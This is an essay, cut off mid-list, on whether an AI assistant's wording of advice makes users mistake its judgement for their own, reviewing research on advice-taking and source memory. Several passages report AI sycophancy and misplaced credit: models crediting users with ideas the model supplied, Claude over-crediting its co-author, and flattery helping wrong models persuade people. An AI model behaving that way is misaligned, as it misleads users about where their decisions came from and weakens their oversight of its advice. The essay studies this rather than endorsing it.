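# When an AI assistant's advice is taken for one's own judgement

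## What it means to take an assistant's judgement for one's own

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. People use them to look things up, draft text and get advice, such as whether to see a doctor, how to answer a difficult colleague or which of two flats to rent. The assistant often answers "you should", without an "I think" or "I would recommend" to mark the view as its own. It is an open question whether this wording leads people to mistake the assistant's judgement for their own. The answer matters for deciding who is responsible for a decision made with an assistant's help, and how much weight to give a person's approval of an AI system's proposal.

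Dana, our example throughout, has a job offer in another city. She tells an assistant about the salary, the rents and the partner who might not come with her, and asks whether to accept. If the assistant favours accepting, it could word its answer in at least five ways.

- **"I would take it, because..."** The "I" is the assistant. Words like "I would" or "I think" are first-person stance markers: they present a claim as the speaker's view, so Dana can see on the face of the sentence that the opinion is someone else's.
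- **"You should take it."** The sentence is about Dana, and the holder of the opinion has dropped out of it. This is an unmarked recommendation, meaning advice with no sign in the wording that it is the assistant's own view.
- **"The better option is to take it."** Also unmarked, and now Dana has gone too. The grammar is that of "the earlier train is cheaper", a fact about the options that anyone could look up.
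- **"You already seem to lean towards taking it."** Here the view belongs to Dana, and she held it before she asked. "Seem" leaves a trace of an observer, but what the observer reports is her opinion. The report may be true (perhaps she wrote three glowing paragraphs about the job and one line about the drawbacks). If it is false, it is a recommendation in the form of a description.
- **A draft email: "I am delighted to accept your offer..."** The "I" is now Dana herself. The text contains no recommendation at all. It takes the decision as made.

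Dana knows in all five cases that she is reading an assistant's output, so the grammar can present a view as hers without her believing that it is. Human advisers often talk this way too, with good reason. Indiana University's guide to pragmatics, following the philosopher John Searle, defines advice as suggesting a future action that the adviser believes will benefit the hearer, without committing the hearer to doing it. Habgood-Coote (2024), in *Thinking Together*, treats advising as a way of thinking together. The adviser works on the problem as if they shared it, but the problem, the relevant reasons and the responsibility for deciding stay with the person who asked. On this account, "you should" in advice is shorthand for something like "given what you want, this is best". He notes that English speakers keep "I advise" for strong recommendations.

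An unmarked recommendation such as "you should take it" is normal English, but it is likely to confuse. The reasons behind it are Dana's, since they come from her account of her own life. The assistant weighed those reasons, though, and the wording doesn't show the difference.

### Four things that come apart

When people say that an assistant "made up Dana's mind", they can mean any of four things. The advice may have influenced her. She may have adopted the assistant's judgement, meaning that she came to hold it because the assistant gave it. The advice may have moved her without her realising. Or she may believe that the judgement was hers from the start.

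Suppose Dana was set on refusing the job, and is undecided after reading the assistant's answer, which favours taking it. The advice has influenced her, and she would readily say so, but she hasn't adopted the assistant's judgement, because she still doesn't favour the job. When a question has a numerical answer, psychologists measure this kind of shift as the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. Influence that people recognise can be large. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on personalised AI advice, kept the recommendation and the evidence the same and varied whether the arguments were tailored to the user's circumstances. Tailoring raised the rate of reconsideration from 35.0% to 59.2%. Participants also reported greater influence, but their ratings of the AI's intelligence,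 correctness and trustworthiness showed no detectable change.

Adopting an assistant's judgement need not involve any mistake either. Dana reads the reasons, checks the rents, has a long talk with her partner and accepts. She tells her friends, "The assistant talked me into it," and she is right. *From Content to Strategy* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI to handle difficult conversations, reports a similar case. One participant could set out the AI's method step by step (empathy first, then reasons, then suggestions) and used the same order when talking to other people. Some participants felt that they had absorbed such strategies until the knowledge became their own. A habit may be a person's own even if she remembers where she got it.

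An assistant can influence people without their noticing, even when they don't adopt its judgement. Say the answer opens with the salary and returns to it in every paragraph. Dana rejects the recommendation, stays in her job and asks her employer for a raise. She is right to call the plan her own, because nobody suggested it to her. She would also say, sincerely, that the answer made no difference, but she would be wrong, because she had hardly been thinking about money that morning.

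The last of the four, source misattribution, means crediting an idea to the wrong source, here to oneself instead of the assistant. It can happen even when the assistant didn't influence the decision. Suppose Dana had decided to go before she opened the app, and the assistant mentions that the new city has a direct train to her mother's town. This doesn't affect her decision, but a month later she tells her mother about the train as something she had worked out for herself. More often, presumably, misattribution follows influence. The answer changes Dana's mind in October, and she is well aware of it at the time, but by spring she remembers having always wanted to leave.

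The four are not completely independent, because adoption and unnoticed influence are both forms of influence. But evidence for one is not evidence for the next. An experiment can show that advice influences people without showing whether they noticed, and people who didn't notice have not necessarily claimed the advice as their own idea.

Whether Dana gets the source right depends on what psychologists call source monitoring, the process of working out where a memory or an idea came from. Mitchell and MacPherson (2017), in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Source Memory*, illustrate it with a researcher who has an insight about some data and must judge whether it is new or something a colleague said. Their example of a harmless failure is recommending a restaurant to the friend who told you about it. According to *The effect of disagreement on children’s source memory performance*, people seem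 to acquire most of their beliefs without recording the source, and to infer it afterwards from what they remember of the occasion. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI Memory Gap* that people can get the source wrong when questioned a week after working with a chatbot.

A judgement is harder to trace to its source than a restaurant tip. Dana supplied the facts and preferences, and the assistant weighed them and perhaps added a consideration or two that she had missed. When she later says "it was my decision", she is correct, but there may be no clear answer to whether it was her idea.

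### Borrowing a judgement and owning it

People can take a doctor's advice with a clear conscience, so getting a judgement from somewhere else is not in itself a fault. A judgement can become one's own when one reflects on it and adopts it for reasons, which is roughly what advice is for. Habgood-Coote's account explicitly leaves room for this, because the person who asked decides, after the joint thinking, whether to follow the advice.

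Taking an assistant's judgement for one's own differs from merely accepting its advice in how the person relates to the reasons. It depends on whether Dana can say why the job is the better choice, in terms she would defend, and whether she would reconsider if the assistant had the rents wrong. Habgood-Coote contrasts a parent's order with a parent's advice. A teenager told to be home by 10:30 can only ask the parent to relent. If the parent advises against more than two beers, the teenager can ask what would be so bad about a third, and a parent who loses that argument has to withdraw the advice. Advice depends on the reasons behind it, and the person receiving it is entitled to test them.

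Habgood-Coote also describes a case in which the adviser recommends nothing. Fred may move away from his home town, where his partner is staying, and he talks to his friend Alex. Alex only asks questions about the relationship, ways of managing the distance, and what the partner thinks. Habgood-Coote still counts this as advising, and he thinks that when such questions help someone deliberate well, the adviser deserves partial credit for the quality of the decision. If he is right, two parties can share credit for a judgement, and an assistant that only asked Dana good questions would deserve some of the credit for hers.

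A recent concept covers much of the same ground from the side of the risks. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, define belief offloading as the use of outside resources, whether intentional or not, to form, maintain or revise a belief. They set three conditions for a case involving an AI system:

1. **Dependence.** The person comes to believe something at least partly because of the system's output.
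2. **Commitment or action.** The person then reasons from the belief or acts on it.
3. **Sustained conformity.** The person's later thinking and conduct stay in line with what the system first said.

The paper's main example is a newcomer to Cambridge who asks a chatbot where to buy groceries. It suggests Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket. The newcomer starts shopping there regularly and comes to be seen as the sort of person who does, although their own values would have led them to the cheaper ALDI. If the chatbot had instead laid out distances, prices and quality and left the choice open, the newcomer would have handed over only the search. The paper calls this delegation and sums it up as "research this; I'll decide".

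The most important part of the proposal for Dana's case is its remark that dependence concerns how the belief actually came about. A person can therefore meet this condition while feeling entirely autonomous. Belief offloading is thus a kind of lasting adoption, whether or not the person noticed the influence or remembers the source.

The three conditions have a gap, though. The Dana who checked the rents and argued it out with her partner also depends on the output, acts on it and sticks to it. Read literally, the conditions count her as having offloaded her belief, which seems wrong. The paper's distinction between delegating and offloading excludes her, because it describes offloading as endorsing a claim primarily because the AI system endorsed it. This relies heavily on the word "primarily", and someone's primary reason for endorsing a claim is hard to observe from outside. The paper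 is conceptual and reports no data on how often any of this happens.

### From wording to oversight

The worry about "you should" rests on three linked claims. The first is that the wording of advice affects whom people credit with the judgement. The second is that this affects how hard they examine it. The third is that how hard they examine it affects whether they can answer for the decision and whether their approval works as a check on the system. The evidence for these claims is very uneven.

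No published study seems to have directly tested how wording affects attribution, for example by giving people identical advice, with "I think you should" for some and "you should" for others, and then asking whose judgement it was. One of the few that come close is *Rewriting the Self* (Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues, 2026), in which 28 people wrote about something stressful and then read a more hopeful version by the language model GPT-4o. The new version kept the writer's own "I", much like the draft email in Dana's case. Participants' sense of owning the text fell by 1.93 points on a five-point scale, compared with what they had written themselves, and 78.6% reported a drop, which suggests that the pronoun alone is usually not enough to transfer ownership. Yet some said that the suggestions felt like they were "really coming from me", while another participant's reaction was "Why are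 you trying to be me?" The study had no second-person version for comparison, so it cannot isolate what the "I" contributed.

Style may matter more than pronouns. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), AI suggestions lowered writers' sense of ownership by about one point on a seven-point scale, and suggestions in the writer's habitual phrasing restored part of it. However, both results concern text. Dana could find the draft email stilted and unlike her, but still be sure that accepting the job was her own idea.

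In a doctoral thesis, Hashemi Novin found that how directly a chatbot phrased its advice had no independent effect on whether users followed it. Users held the chatbot less responsible for the outcome when its advice matched what they had already preferred. Telling Dana "you already seem to lean towards taking it" may have a similar effect, although the thesis looked at advice that really did match users' preferences, whereas the sentence to Dana only states a match.

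Some evidence also suggests that people do not take all the credit when they could. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports that people who received AI advice on planning events were more confident in the AI afterwards. The paper interprets this as a sign that participants gave the system some of the credit for what they had learnt.

Yang and colleagues also provide direct but limited evidence that people scrutinize text differently depending on whether they attribute it to themselves or to someone else. Participants who experienced the rewritten text as a mirror of their own thoughts found it easier to take in. Those who experienced it as outside advice judged it as they would a stranger's or a friend's, and often dismissed it. One said, "If it's AI who says it, I really don't care about what it thinks." The direction of the effect is unclear,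 however, because the paper reports that people saw the text as an outsider's when it did not resemble them. Their disagreement may therefore have come before the sense of an outside voice. Nearly all the participants were graduate students, and the researchers did not assign them to view the AI in a particular way.

Accountability and oversight depend on scrutiny partly as a matter of logic. A sign-off is a person's formal approval of a decision or document that an AI system proposed or drafted. Dana gives a small one when she sends the email. At the company that is hiring her, a manager may have given a larger one by approving a shortlist that software had ranked. If the manager looked at the ranking, found it sensible and signed, the signature adds little to the software's ranking. It adds more if the manager brought an independent judgement, meaning a view formed before seeing the recommendation.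 Guingrich and colleagues describe how that independence might wear away. A manager who works with AI rankings for long enough may come to assess candidates by the system's criteria even when thinking alone. Their case is hypothetical, and only observation can show how often people sign off without scrutiny in practice.

The later steps do not depend on the first one being true. Even if the pronoun makes no difference, Dana may still forget by spring where her reasons came from, or accept the advice without scrutiny because she half wanted to hear it.

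## Why the grammar of a recommendation might matter

The wording of an answer could lead Dana to take its advice for her own judgement in at least four ways. It could leave out the speaker, so that she has less to remember the source by. It could address her as "you", which is how people sometimes talk to themselves. The same "you" could draw her into the scene that the advice describes. Or the answer could credit her with the idea. Most of the relevant research is about something else, such as Turkish verb forms or the passages that people highlight in novels, so applying each argument to Dana's job offer takes an extra inference. There is also a good case that "you should" has the opposite effect, because it reminds people that somebody else is talking.

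### Leaving out the speaker

People often infer where a belief came from by what they remember of the occasion, so "I would take it" could remind Dana a month later that somebody was giving an opinion. With the two unmarked recommendations, she would have to rely on other memories, such as the look of the chat window.

Comparing Turkish and English speakers is one way to test whether grammar can help people remember the source of information. Turkish speakers who describe a past event must choose a verb form that shows whether they witnessed it or only heard about it or inferred it. English speakers can leave this out. If marking the source helps, Turkish speakers should remember it better.

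The results are mixed. In *Does obligatory linguistic marking of source of evidence affect source memory?*, Tosun, Vaid and Geraci (2013) found that Turkish-speaking adults remembered firsthand information and its source better, an advantage that English-speaking adults did not show. But *Does source reliability moderate the survival processing effect?* cites this result alongside two contrary ones. In one experiment, Turkish and English speakers saw photographs that either showed an event or gave clues to it, and both groups tended to report having seen events they had only inferred. In the other, Korean children did no better than English-speaking children at tracking the sources of their beliefs, although Korean grammar also marks sources.

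Any advantage may also be temporary. Tosun and Vaid describe earlier research in which Turkish-speaking four-year-olds were better at source monitoring than English-speaking ones, but the gap had closed by age six. According to *Does evidentiality support source monitoring and false belief understanding?*, Turkish three- and four-year-olds who were good at using the form for witnessed events were also better at source monitoring, but skill with the form for inferred events did not predict it.

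Turkish verb forms also differ somewhat from "I think". They show how a speaker came to know something, whereas "I think" shows whose opinion it is (and often just that the speaker isn't sure). Still, the basic argument is sensible, because Dana can't use a cue that isn't there. The doubt is over how much one pronoun adds when she has other cues. If the missing speaker is what matters, "you should take it" and "the better option is to take it" should cause about the same amount of misattribution, and "I would take it" should cause less. The draft email should cause at least as much as the unmarked recommendations, since Dana is the only speaker in it.

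This would be awkward for people who want chatbots to stop using "I". Cooperman (2026) argues in *The Simple Change Tech Bros Refuse to Make* that the pronoun encourages users to treat a program as a person, and suggests wordings such as "Try another approach" instead. The blogger entropictide, in *The You Without An I*, recommends a standing instruction that forbids the first person. Both proposals would remove the clearest sign that a piece of advice is the assistant's. But an assistant can avoid "I" and still show that the advice is its own. ChatGPT gave Cooperman "The system suggests trying another approach" as an example of how clumsy sentences get without "I", and although the wording is a bit clumsy, it names the source of the advice.

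### "You" in one's own head

People sometimes give themselves orders as though speaking to somebody else. Zell, Warriner and Albarracín (2012), in *Splitting of the mind*, asked students to read short scenarios and write down what the main character would be thinking to himself or herself. The researchers counted how often the character used "you" or an imperative such as "act nice". Both were more common when things went badly, when the character was free to choose, and when the character was in the middle of doing something.

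Dolcos and Albarracin (2014), in *The inner speech of behavioral regulation*, then tested whether the pronoun makes a difference. In one of three experiments, students prepared for a set of anagrams by writing themselves advice, some starting every sentence with "you" and others with "I". The "you" group solved 17.6 anagrams on average, the "I" group 15.6, and a group that wrote nothing 15.5. In another, students who advised themselves as "you" planned 12.6 hours of exercise over the next two weeks, compared with 10.3 hours for those who used "I", although this difference was barely statistically significant.

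Their explanation, which is more relevant to Dana than the anagrams are, is that parents and teachers steer children with sentences like "You need to stay focused", and children gradually start using these instructions on themselves, pronoun included. If that is right, everyone has some experience of making another person's "you should" their own, and an assistant's advice arrives in a familiar form. Adults also use "you" to state some of their own conclusions. Smithsonian Magazine reports that when researchers asked people to draw a lesson from a bad experience, 46% used "you" in the general sense at least once, compared with 10% of people who only recalled a bad experience.

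The experiments can't show that anyone would mistake another speaker's "you" for their own, because the students wrote the advice themselves and knew it. The BPS Research Digest (2014) also questioned whether writing advice down is equivalent to inner speech, and expected many readers to be disappointed that all the participants were psychology students.

Besides, "you" is rare in self-talk. Zell and colleagues found it most often when characters were making free choices, and even then in only 9% of statements. Imperatives appeared in 18%, so a bare "take it" should sound more like Dana's own thinking than "you should take it" does. I think this argument is weak on its own, and "I" is at least as plausible as "you" as the pronoun of inner speech.

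If resemblance to self-talk matters, "you should take it" should lead to more misattribution than "I would take it" or "the better option is to take it". The draft email might also pass for Dana's own thinking, because "I am delighted" describes a feeling and, according to Dolcos and Albarracin, people tend to use "I" when they talk to themselves about their feelings.

### Seeing it from the inside

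The word "you" can also change the viewpoint from which people imagine a scene. In *When You and I Share Perspectives* (2009), Brunyé, Ditman and colleagues had people read short sentences about everyday actions and then judge whether a picture showed the action. Some pictures showed an action, such as peeling a cucumber, as the person doing it would see it, and others as an onlooker would. A summary from the same laboratory, *Pronouns and Visual Perspective-Taking*, reports that people responded faster to the actor's view after "You are peeling the cucumber" or "I am peeling the cucumber", and faster to the onlooker's view after "He is". In a second experiment, a little background before the sentence was enough to make people take the onlooker's view after "I" as well, so only "you" reliably put readers in the actor's place.

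The choice of pronoun seems to affect memory too. In *Simulating an enactment effect*, Ditman, Brunyé and colleagues (2010) found that people remembered the actions in a short scenario better if it addressed them as "you" than if it used "I" or "he". The advantage appeared after ten minutes in one experiment and after three days in another, but not for descriptive details. If people remember a piece of advice vividly but forget its source, they could mistake it for their own judgement. However, the experiments tested memory for the scenarios, not for who had told them.

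A bigger problem is that the inside view is of the action, while Dana's question is about a judgement. "You should take it" may help her picture herself unpacking boxes in the new city, but that doesn't mean she will remember concluding on her own that she ought to go.

Japanese speakers can drop the subject of a sentence when the context makes it clear. *The case of the missing pronouns* (2013) reports that the viewpoint effect appeared only when the sentences included a pronoun, yet readers easily tracked who was doing what in both cases. This is some evidence that people can know whose action it is without imagining it from a particular viewpoint. The sentence about the better option should likewise have no viewpoint effect on Dana, since it doesn't mention a person.

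"You" can also mean people in general, as in "you win some, you lose some", and an assistant may well mix the two uses ("You should take it. You can always move back."). Orvell, Kross and Gelman (2020), in *"You" speaks to me*, compared passages that Kindle readers had highlighted in 56 novels with passages they had not. The general "you" appeared in 26% of the highlighted passages and 3% of the others.

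Most of that large apparent effect probably comes from what the passages were about. When the researchers kept the statement the same and changed only the pronoun, the effect was tiny. Participants rated how much each statement resonated with them on a five-point scale, giving an average of 2.94 to statements with "you" and 2.86 to the same statements with "I". Replacing "you" with "people" lowered the ratings by a similar amount, which suggests that part of the appeal of "you" is that it seems to address the reader directly.

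Impersonal wording may have a stronger effect on what people accept as correct. In *How Spanish speakers express norms using generic person markers* (2022), Salvador, Orvell and colleagues gave Spanish speakers pairs of unfamiliar behaviours and asked which was the right way to do things. One behaviour in each pair was described using "I". When the other was described using the impersonal "se", a construction with no grammatical agent, people chose it in 78% of trials. They chose behaviours described with the formal "you" in 61% of trials and those with the informal "you" in 55%, which was not reliably better than chance.

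Of Dana's five sentences, "the better option is to take it" is the closest to "se". If she makes a judgement her own because it strikes her as simply correct, that sentence is a greater concern than "you should". But a judgement can resonate with someone or seem correct without their taking it for their own, just as people can find a line in a novel moving or obviously true and still know that they didn't write it.

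### Telling users that the idea was theirs

An assistant's answer can also credit the user outright, with phrases such as "building on your insight". In *Dead Cognitions*, Tuor (2026) uses the term "attribution laundering" for when a model does substantial thinking and then words the result as though the user had done it. He considers this a form of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. He argues that an attentive user can notice ordinary flattery, but that misplaced credit is easier to overlook because the user was there throughout and typed the prompts.

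Tuor's main illustration is a pair of replies to a muddled prompt. One begins, "I think you may be conflating two separate issues," and offers to disentangle them. The other begins, "You're touching on a really important tension here," and offers to draw out what the user is getting at. Tuor objects that the user had no coherent point, and that the second, warmer reply credits the user with one the model supplied.

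He expects people who compare the two replies to prefer the warmer one almost every time. Developers train models partly on such comparisons, so he concludes that training rewards misplaced credit. He also thinks the problem reinforces itself, because users who keep getting credit for the model's work lose track of what they can do alone and become less able to notice when the credit is misplaced.

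Both replies contain the words "I think", but the warmer one uses them in offering to draw out "what I think you're getting at". Saying "I think" is therefore not enough to show whose judgement the advice reflects, because the assistant may be giving its opinion about what the user already believes. "You already seem to lean towards taking it" is also an opinion of that kind. If Dana had no such leaning, the assistant has given her a false account of where the judgement came from, and she may remember that account.

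Tuor wrote the essay with Claude, lists it as co-author, and coloured the text green for ideas he originated and blue for ideas Claude originated or developed. By character count, 28% of the coloured text is green and 72% is blue. Length is a poor guide to importance, however, and Tuor admits that he is unsure where to draw the line between the two categories.

The list of prompts in his appendix is more informative. His second prompt already contains the central idea, that a chatbot might persuade users that they contributed more than they did. Later he had to correct Claude's colouring, pointing out that the colour scheme had been his own idea and that Claude had credited him with spotting a gap in the literature when Claude had done the literature review. This is a real case of an assistant giving a user too much credit, although he was well placed to catch it because he was writing an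 essay on that subject.

Tuor's essay reports no experiment in which people rated the two replies, and he did not measure whether users believe the credit they receive. His argument has an advantage over those about pronouns because it doesn't need Dana to draw any subtle inference from grammar. It predicts the most misattribution from "you already seem to lean towards taking it", and little difference between "I would take it", "you should take it" and "the better option is to take it".

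### Why "you" may point to someone else

"You should take it" makes sense only if someone is speaking. entropictide describes pronouns as positions, with an "I" in one place addressing a "you" in another. Dana can't be "you" unless something is addressing her, even if the word "I" never appears. Research on self-talk partly supports this. Zell and colleagues describe people who call themselves "you" as talking to themselves as if to another person, so the word seems to imply a second party even when only one person is involved.

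If an assistant tells Dana "the better option is to take it", she can repeat the sentence to herself or to her mother without changing a word, because it contains no "you". To make "you should take it" her own, she has to change it to "I should take it", and doing so might remind her that the sentence came from elsewhere. "I would take it" also needs no change, because if she remembers the words but forgets the chat, the "I" refers to her.

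The chat window also shows who wrote what, regardless of the grammar. While she is reading, this is probably a stronger cue than any pronoun. It should help less once she has closed the app, and not at all if she copies the answer into her own notes.

Commands can also provoke resistance, and Dana may well remember an order that annoyed her. Tuor grants that a user who believes a chatbot is telling them what to do "retains some critical distance". The closest experimental evidence comes from *Anticipating disagreement enhances source memory in English- and Turkish-speaking preschool children*, which reports a test of 160 three- and four-year-olds who had either seen something for themselves or heard about it from the experimenter. When they expected their listener to disagree, all except the English-speaking three-year-olds were better at recalling that they had seen something than that they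 had heard about it.

This only weakly supports the argument about resistance. Dana was told the advice, and being told is the kind of source that the children remembered less well. The children were also preparing to disagree with a listener, whereas Dana would be resisting the source itself. And a mild "you should" in reply to her own question is hardly an order.

The argument about a second party seems stronger to me than the one about resistance. It is also compatible with "you" affecting Dana in other ways. Because the advice addressed her, she could both picture the move vividly and remember that the advice came from someone else.

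### How the predictions differ

The most useful comparison is between "you should take it" and "the better option is to take it". If misattribution happens because the speaker isn't mentioned, both sentences would be misattributed equally often. If it happens because the advice resembles self-talk or the inside view, "you should" would be misattributed more often. If "you" reminds Dana of a second party, the impersonal sentence would be misattributed more often. An experiment that compared only "I think you should" with "you should" could show that including "I think" matters, but it couldn't distinguish between most of these explanations.

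For each account on its own, the table rates the risk that Dana will later credit herself with the assistant's judgement. The ratings are inferences from the arguments, and nobody has measured the risk.

| Wording | Missing speaker | Self-talk | Inside view | Credit to the user | "You" implies another speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I would take it" | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low while she remembers who "I" was |
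| "You should take it" | High | High | High | Low | Low |
| "The better option is to take it" | High | Low | Low | Low | High |
| "You already seem to lean towards taking it" | Medium, since "seem" hints at an observer | Low | Medium, since it describes a state of mind more than an action | High | Low |
| Draft email: "I am delighted to accept" | High | High | Unclear, since "I" works less reliably than "you" | Medium, since it presents the decision as hers without praising her for it | High once it leaves the chat window |

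## Experiments on weighing advice against one's own opinion

In decades of experiments, people have usually given their own estimates more weight than equally good estimates from somebody else. This tendency is the main reason it matters if Dana mistakes the assistant's judgement for her own, because she may then be less willing to change it than she should be.

### How the experiments work

Most of these experiments use a procedure that psychologists call the judge-adviser system. The participant is the judge, and the adviser may be another participant, an expert or a computer program.

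1. The judge estimates a number, such as the distance between two cities.
2. The judge sees the adviser's estimate of the same number.
3. The judge gives a final estimate, which may be the same as the first.

The researchers then calculate how far the judge moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose Dana guesses that a flat in the new city costs 1,000 a month, an adviser says 1,500, and she settles on 1,200. She has moved 200 of a possible 500, so the weight of advice is 0.4. It would have been 0 if she had stuck to 1,000 and 1 if she had switched to 1,500.

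When two estimates are equally good and their errors are independent, it is generally best to average them, giving the advice a weight of 0.5. If one guess is 100 too high and the other 60 too low, the average is only 20 too high. People tend to move less than that toward the advice, which is called egocentric discounting. *Belief Revision and Delusions* describes a typical result in which a first opinion of 0 and advice of 100 lead to a final opinion of around 30 on average. The classic reference is Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), which also dealt with how advisers gain and lose a reputation. They suggested that people worry more about bad advice from an average adviser than they look forward to good advice.

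People take advice for reasons other than accuracy. In *Taking advice*, Harvey and Fischer (1997) gave participants a little, a moderate amount or a lot of training on a task in which some judgements mattered more than others. They then stopped giving feedback and offered advice. Even well-trained participants took some advice from novices, apparently because they were reluctant to reject help altogether. Participants also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgements, which Harvey and Fischer interpret as a way of sharing responsibility when a mistake would be costly. People who want to share the blame have a reason to remember that there was an adviser, so they should be less likely to mistake the advice for their own judgement.

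Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) give the best overall figure in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*. They combined 129 data sets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39. The true average may be somewhat lower, because some studies with low weights seem to have gone unpublished. The researchers' description of the adviser mattered most. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the description made the adviser sound bad, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it made the adviser sound good. When the description was neutral, people moved 35% of the way on questions with a definite answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as stock forecasts.

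That last figure makes it hard to apply egocentric discounting to Dana, whose question is very subjective. Whether to take a job is also not a numerical estimate, and the meta-analysis left out choices between different kinds of options.

The weights people give to advice tend to cluster at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between, so an average of 0.39 can include many people who ignored the advice and others who adopted it completely. Researchers usually count a move away from the advice as 0, which makes people look slightly more receptive than they are.

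### Why people favour their own estimates

One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's. Dana remembers the three listings that made her say 1,000, but she doesn't know how the adviser arrived at 1,500. In support, Bailey and colleagues cite evidence that people take more advice when they know little about a subject or find the question difficult, which is when they have few reasons of their own.

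Another explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the number one started from. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes the first estimate as making people think less about the advice and adjust too little. The two explanations are compatible, but anchoring differs in that it needs only a starting number, and it could work just as well if that number came from someone else.

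*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that overrating themselves does not fully explain why people favour their own judgements. The study's 89 participants received advice from seven artificial advisers, some better than the participant and some worse, some overconfident and some cautious, and one designed to resemble the participant. In the second of two experiments, the researchers told participants how they compared with each adviser. Participants still favoured their own judgements, even when the adviser's accuracy gave them no reason to.

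That test may not rule out a subtler kind of overconfidence. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) compares the participants to someone who admits that an adviser knows more on average, "but not in this particular case". Such a person has an accurate view of their own ability but ignores it in each decision. Participants missed out on the most benefit when they had the best advisers.

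The remaining explanation is that discounting is sensible, because advisers can be careless, hard to understand or dishonest. Jaquiery tested this idea with computer simulations in the thesis chapter *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context*. Each simulated population had 1,000 agents, and each agent combined its own estimates with advice from others, using a fixed weight. The more accurate agents had more offspring, which inherited their weight with occasional small changes. After 100 generations, the populations had come to favour their own estimates in three situations:

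- **Misleading advice.** Advisers occasionally gave an extreme answer in the wrong direction. When they did so less than 1% of the time, agents evolved to put 70–80% of the weight on their own estimates, roughly what Yaniv and Kleinberger found in people.
- **Noisy advice.** Advisers meant well but were less accurate. About 30% more noise in the advice was enough to produce the same weights.
- **Mismatched confidence.** All agents were equally able and honest, but some expressed themselves more confidently than others, so listeners misjudged how sure an adviser was.

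Unlike people, the simulated agents could not recognise absurd advice or learn whom to trust. So the simulations show that caution can be beneficial, but not that it is why people discount advice. In a later chapter, *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, Jaquiery concedes that participants would earn more in experiments by taking more advice, but argues that they bring habits from a world where trusting too easily can do great harm.

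If caution is the main reason, misattribution is more worrying, because caution applies to other people's opinions and Dana has no reason to be wary of a judgement she believes is her own.

### When the adviser is an AI system

People also discount advice from AI systems, though sometimes less than they discount human advice. In *Seeing Things Differently*, Kumar, Tham and Steyvers (2025) asked participants to estimate how many objects were in a pictured jar. Participants then saw an adviser's estimate, made from the same or a different angle, and could revise their own. All the advice came from people, but the researchers told 75 of the 275 participants that it came from an AI system. On average, participants gave supposed AI advice a weight of 0.46 to 0.49, depending on the shape of the objects, and human advice a weight of 0.38 or 0.39. They also gave more weight to advisers with a better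 view of the jar, which suggests that they considered the quality of the advice and not just its supposed source.

Not every experiment finds a preference for AI advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a forecasting experiment in which participants gave a weight of 0.41 to advice from a personal AI assistant and 0.44 to advice from a human expert. When participants saw recommendations from both a personal assistant and a company's AI system, they gave about a third of the weight to their own first forecast.

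Experiments that present advice as numbers on a screen don't closely resemble a conversation with a chatbot. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model and answered those five again. Some models always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants found out the correct answer after each conversation, they learned to tell the models apart, relying on those that were always right 67% of the time and those that were always wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the models that were always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the models that were always right.

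Dana will get very little feedback of this kind. If she takes the job, she will find out how she likes it, but not how her life would have gone if she had stayed.

Jones and colleagues also found that conversations persuaded people more than a bare statement of the model's answer did. Of the strategies persuaders used, flattery was most closely associated with success. This fits Tuor's worry about assistants that credit users with the assistants' own ideas, although flattering someone is not the same as telling them the idea was theirs.

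There is also evidence that talking to an AI system can leave a decision unchanged. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people decided on a donation after discussing it with a chatbot, discussing it with another person or receiving no advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also more sycophantic. The chatbots gave more facts, stated their opinions more often and justified their recommendations more. But donations did not differ between the three groups, perhaps because people have firmer views about giving money away than about the number of objects in a jar.

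### Moral advice with and without reasons

The research closest to Dana's question is *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), which reports three experiments on everyday moral dilemmas, where there is no answer to look up. In one dilemma, you have promised to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200, then find you could get $300 online. Participants used a slider to show what should be done, from −50 for the selfish option to 50 for the generous one.

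In the first experiment by Landes and colleagues, 189 people read advice written by GPT-4o. The researchers told some of them that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a philosopher with a doctorate. People who read generous advice gave more generous answers than those who read selfish advice, and the supposed adviser made no detectable difference, although participants rated the philosopher as more trustworthy overall. In the donation experiment, Maier and colleagues found that people rated AI advisers more highly but did not donate any differently. Together, these results suggest that people's ratings of an adviser are a bad guide to how much the advice influences them.

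The second experiment let 490 people form an opinion of the adviser. They answered a dilemma, tried out a system called "AdviceAI", and then saw its advice on the dilemma and answered again. During the tryout, AdviceAI gave half of them useful advice. It gave the rest ridiculous advice, telling one participant whose teammates weren't doing their share to try daily interpretive dance. Participants rated the useful version higher, but the advice on the dilemma changed both groups' answers by similar amounts.

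That could mean that people ignore the source and judge the reasons, which would be good news. The third experiment tested this on 663 people. All of them received advice to choose the selfish option, but with different support:

- **Good reasons**, such as what the extra $100 could pay for.
- **No reasons**, just a recommendation followed by a neutral description of the dilemma.
- **Absurd reasons**, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated.

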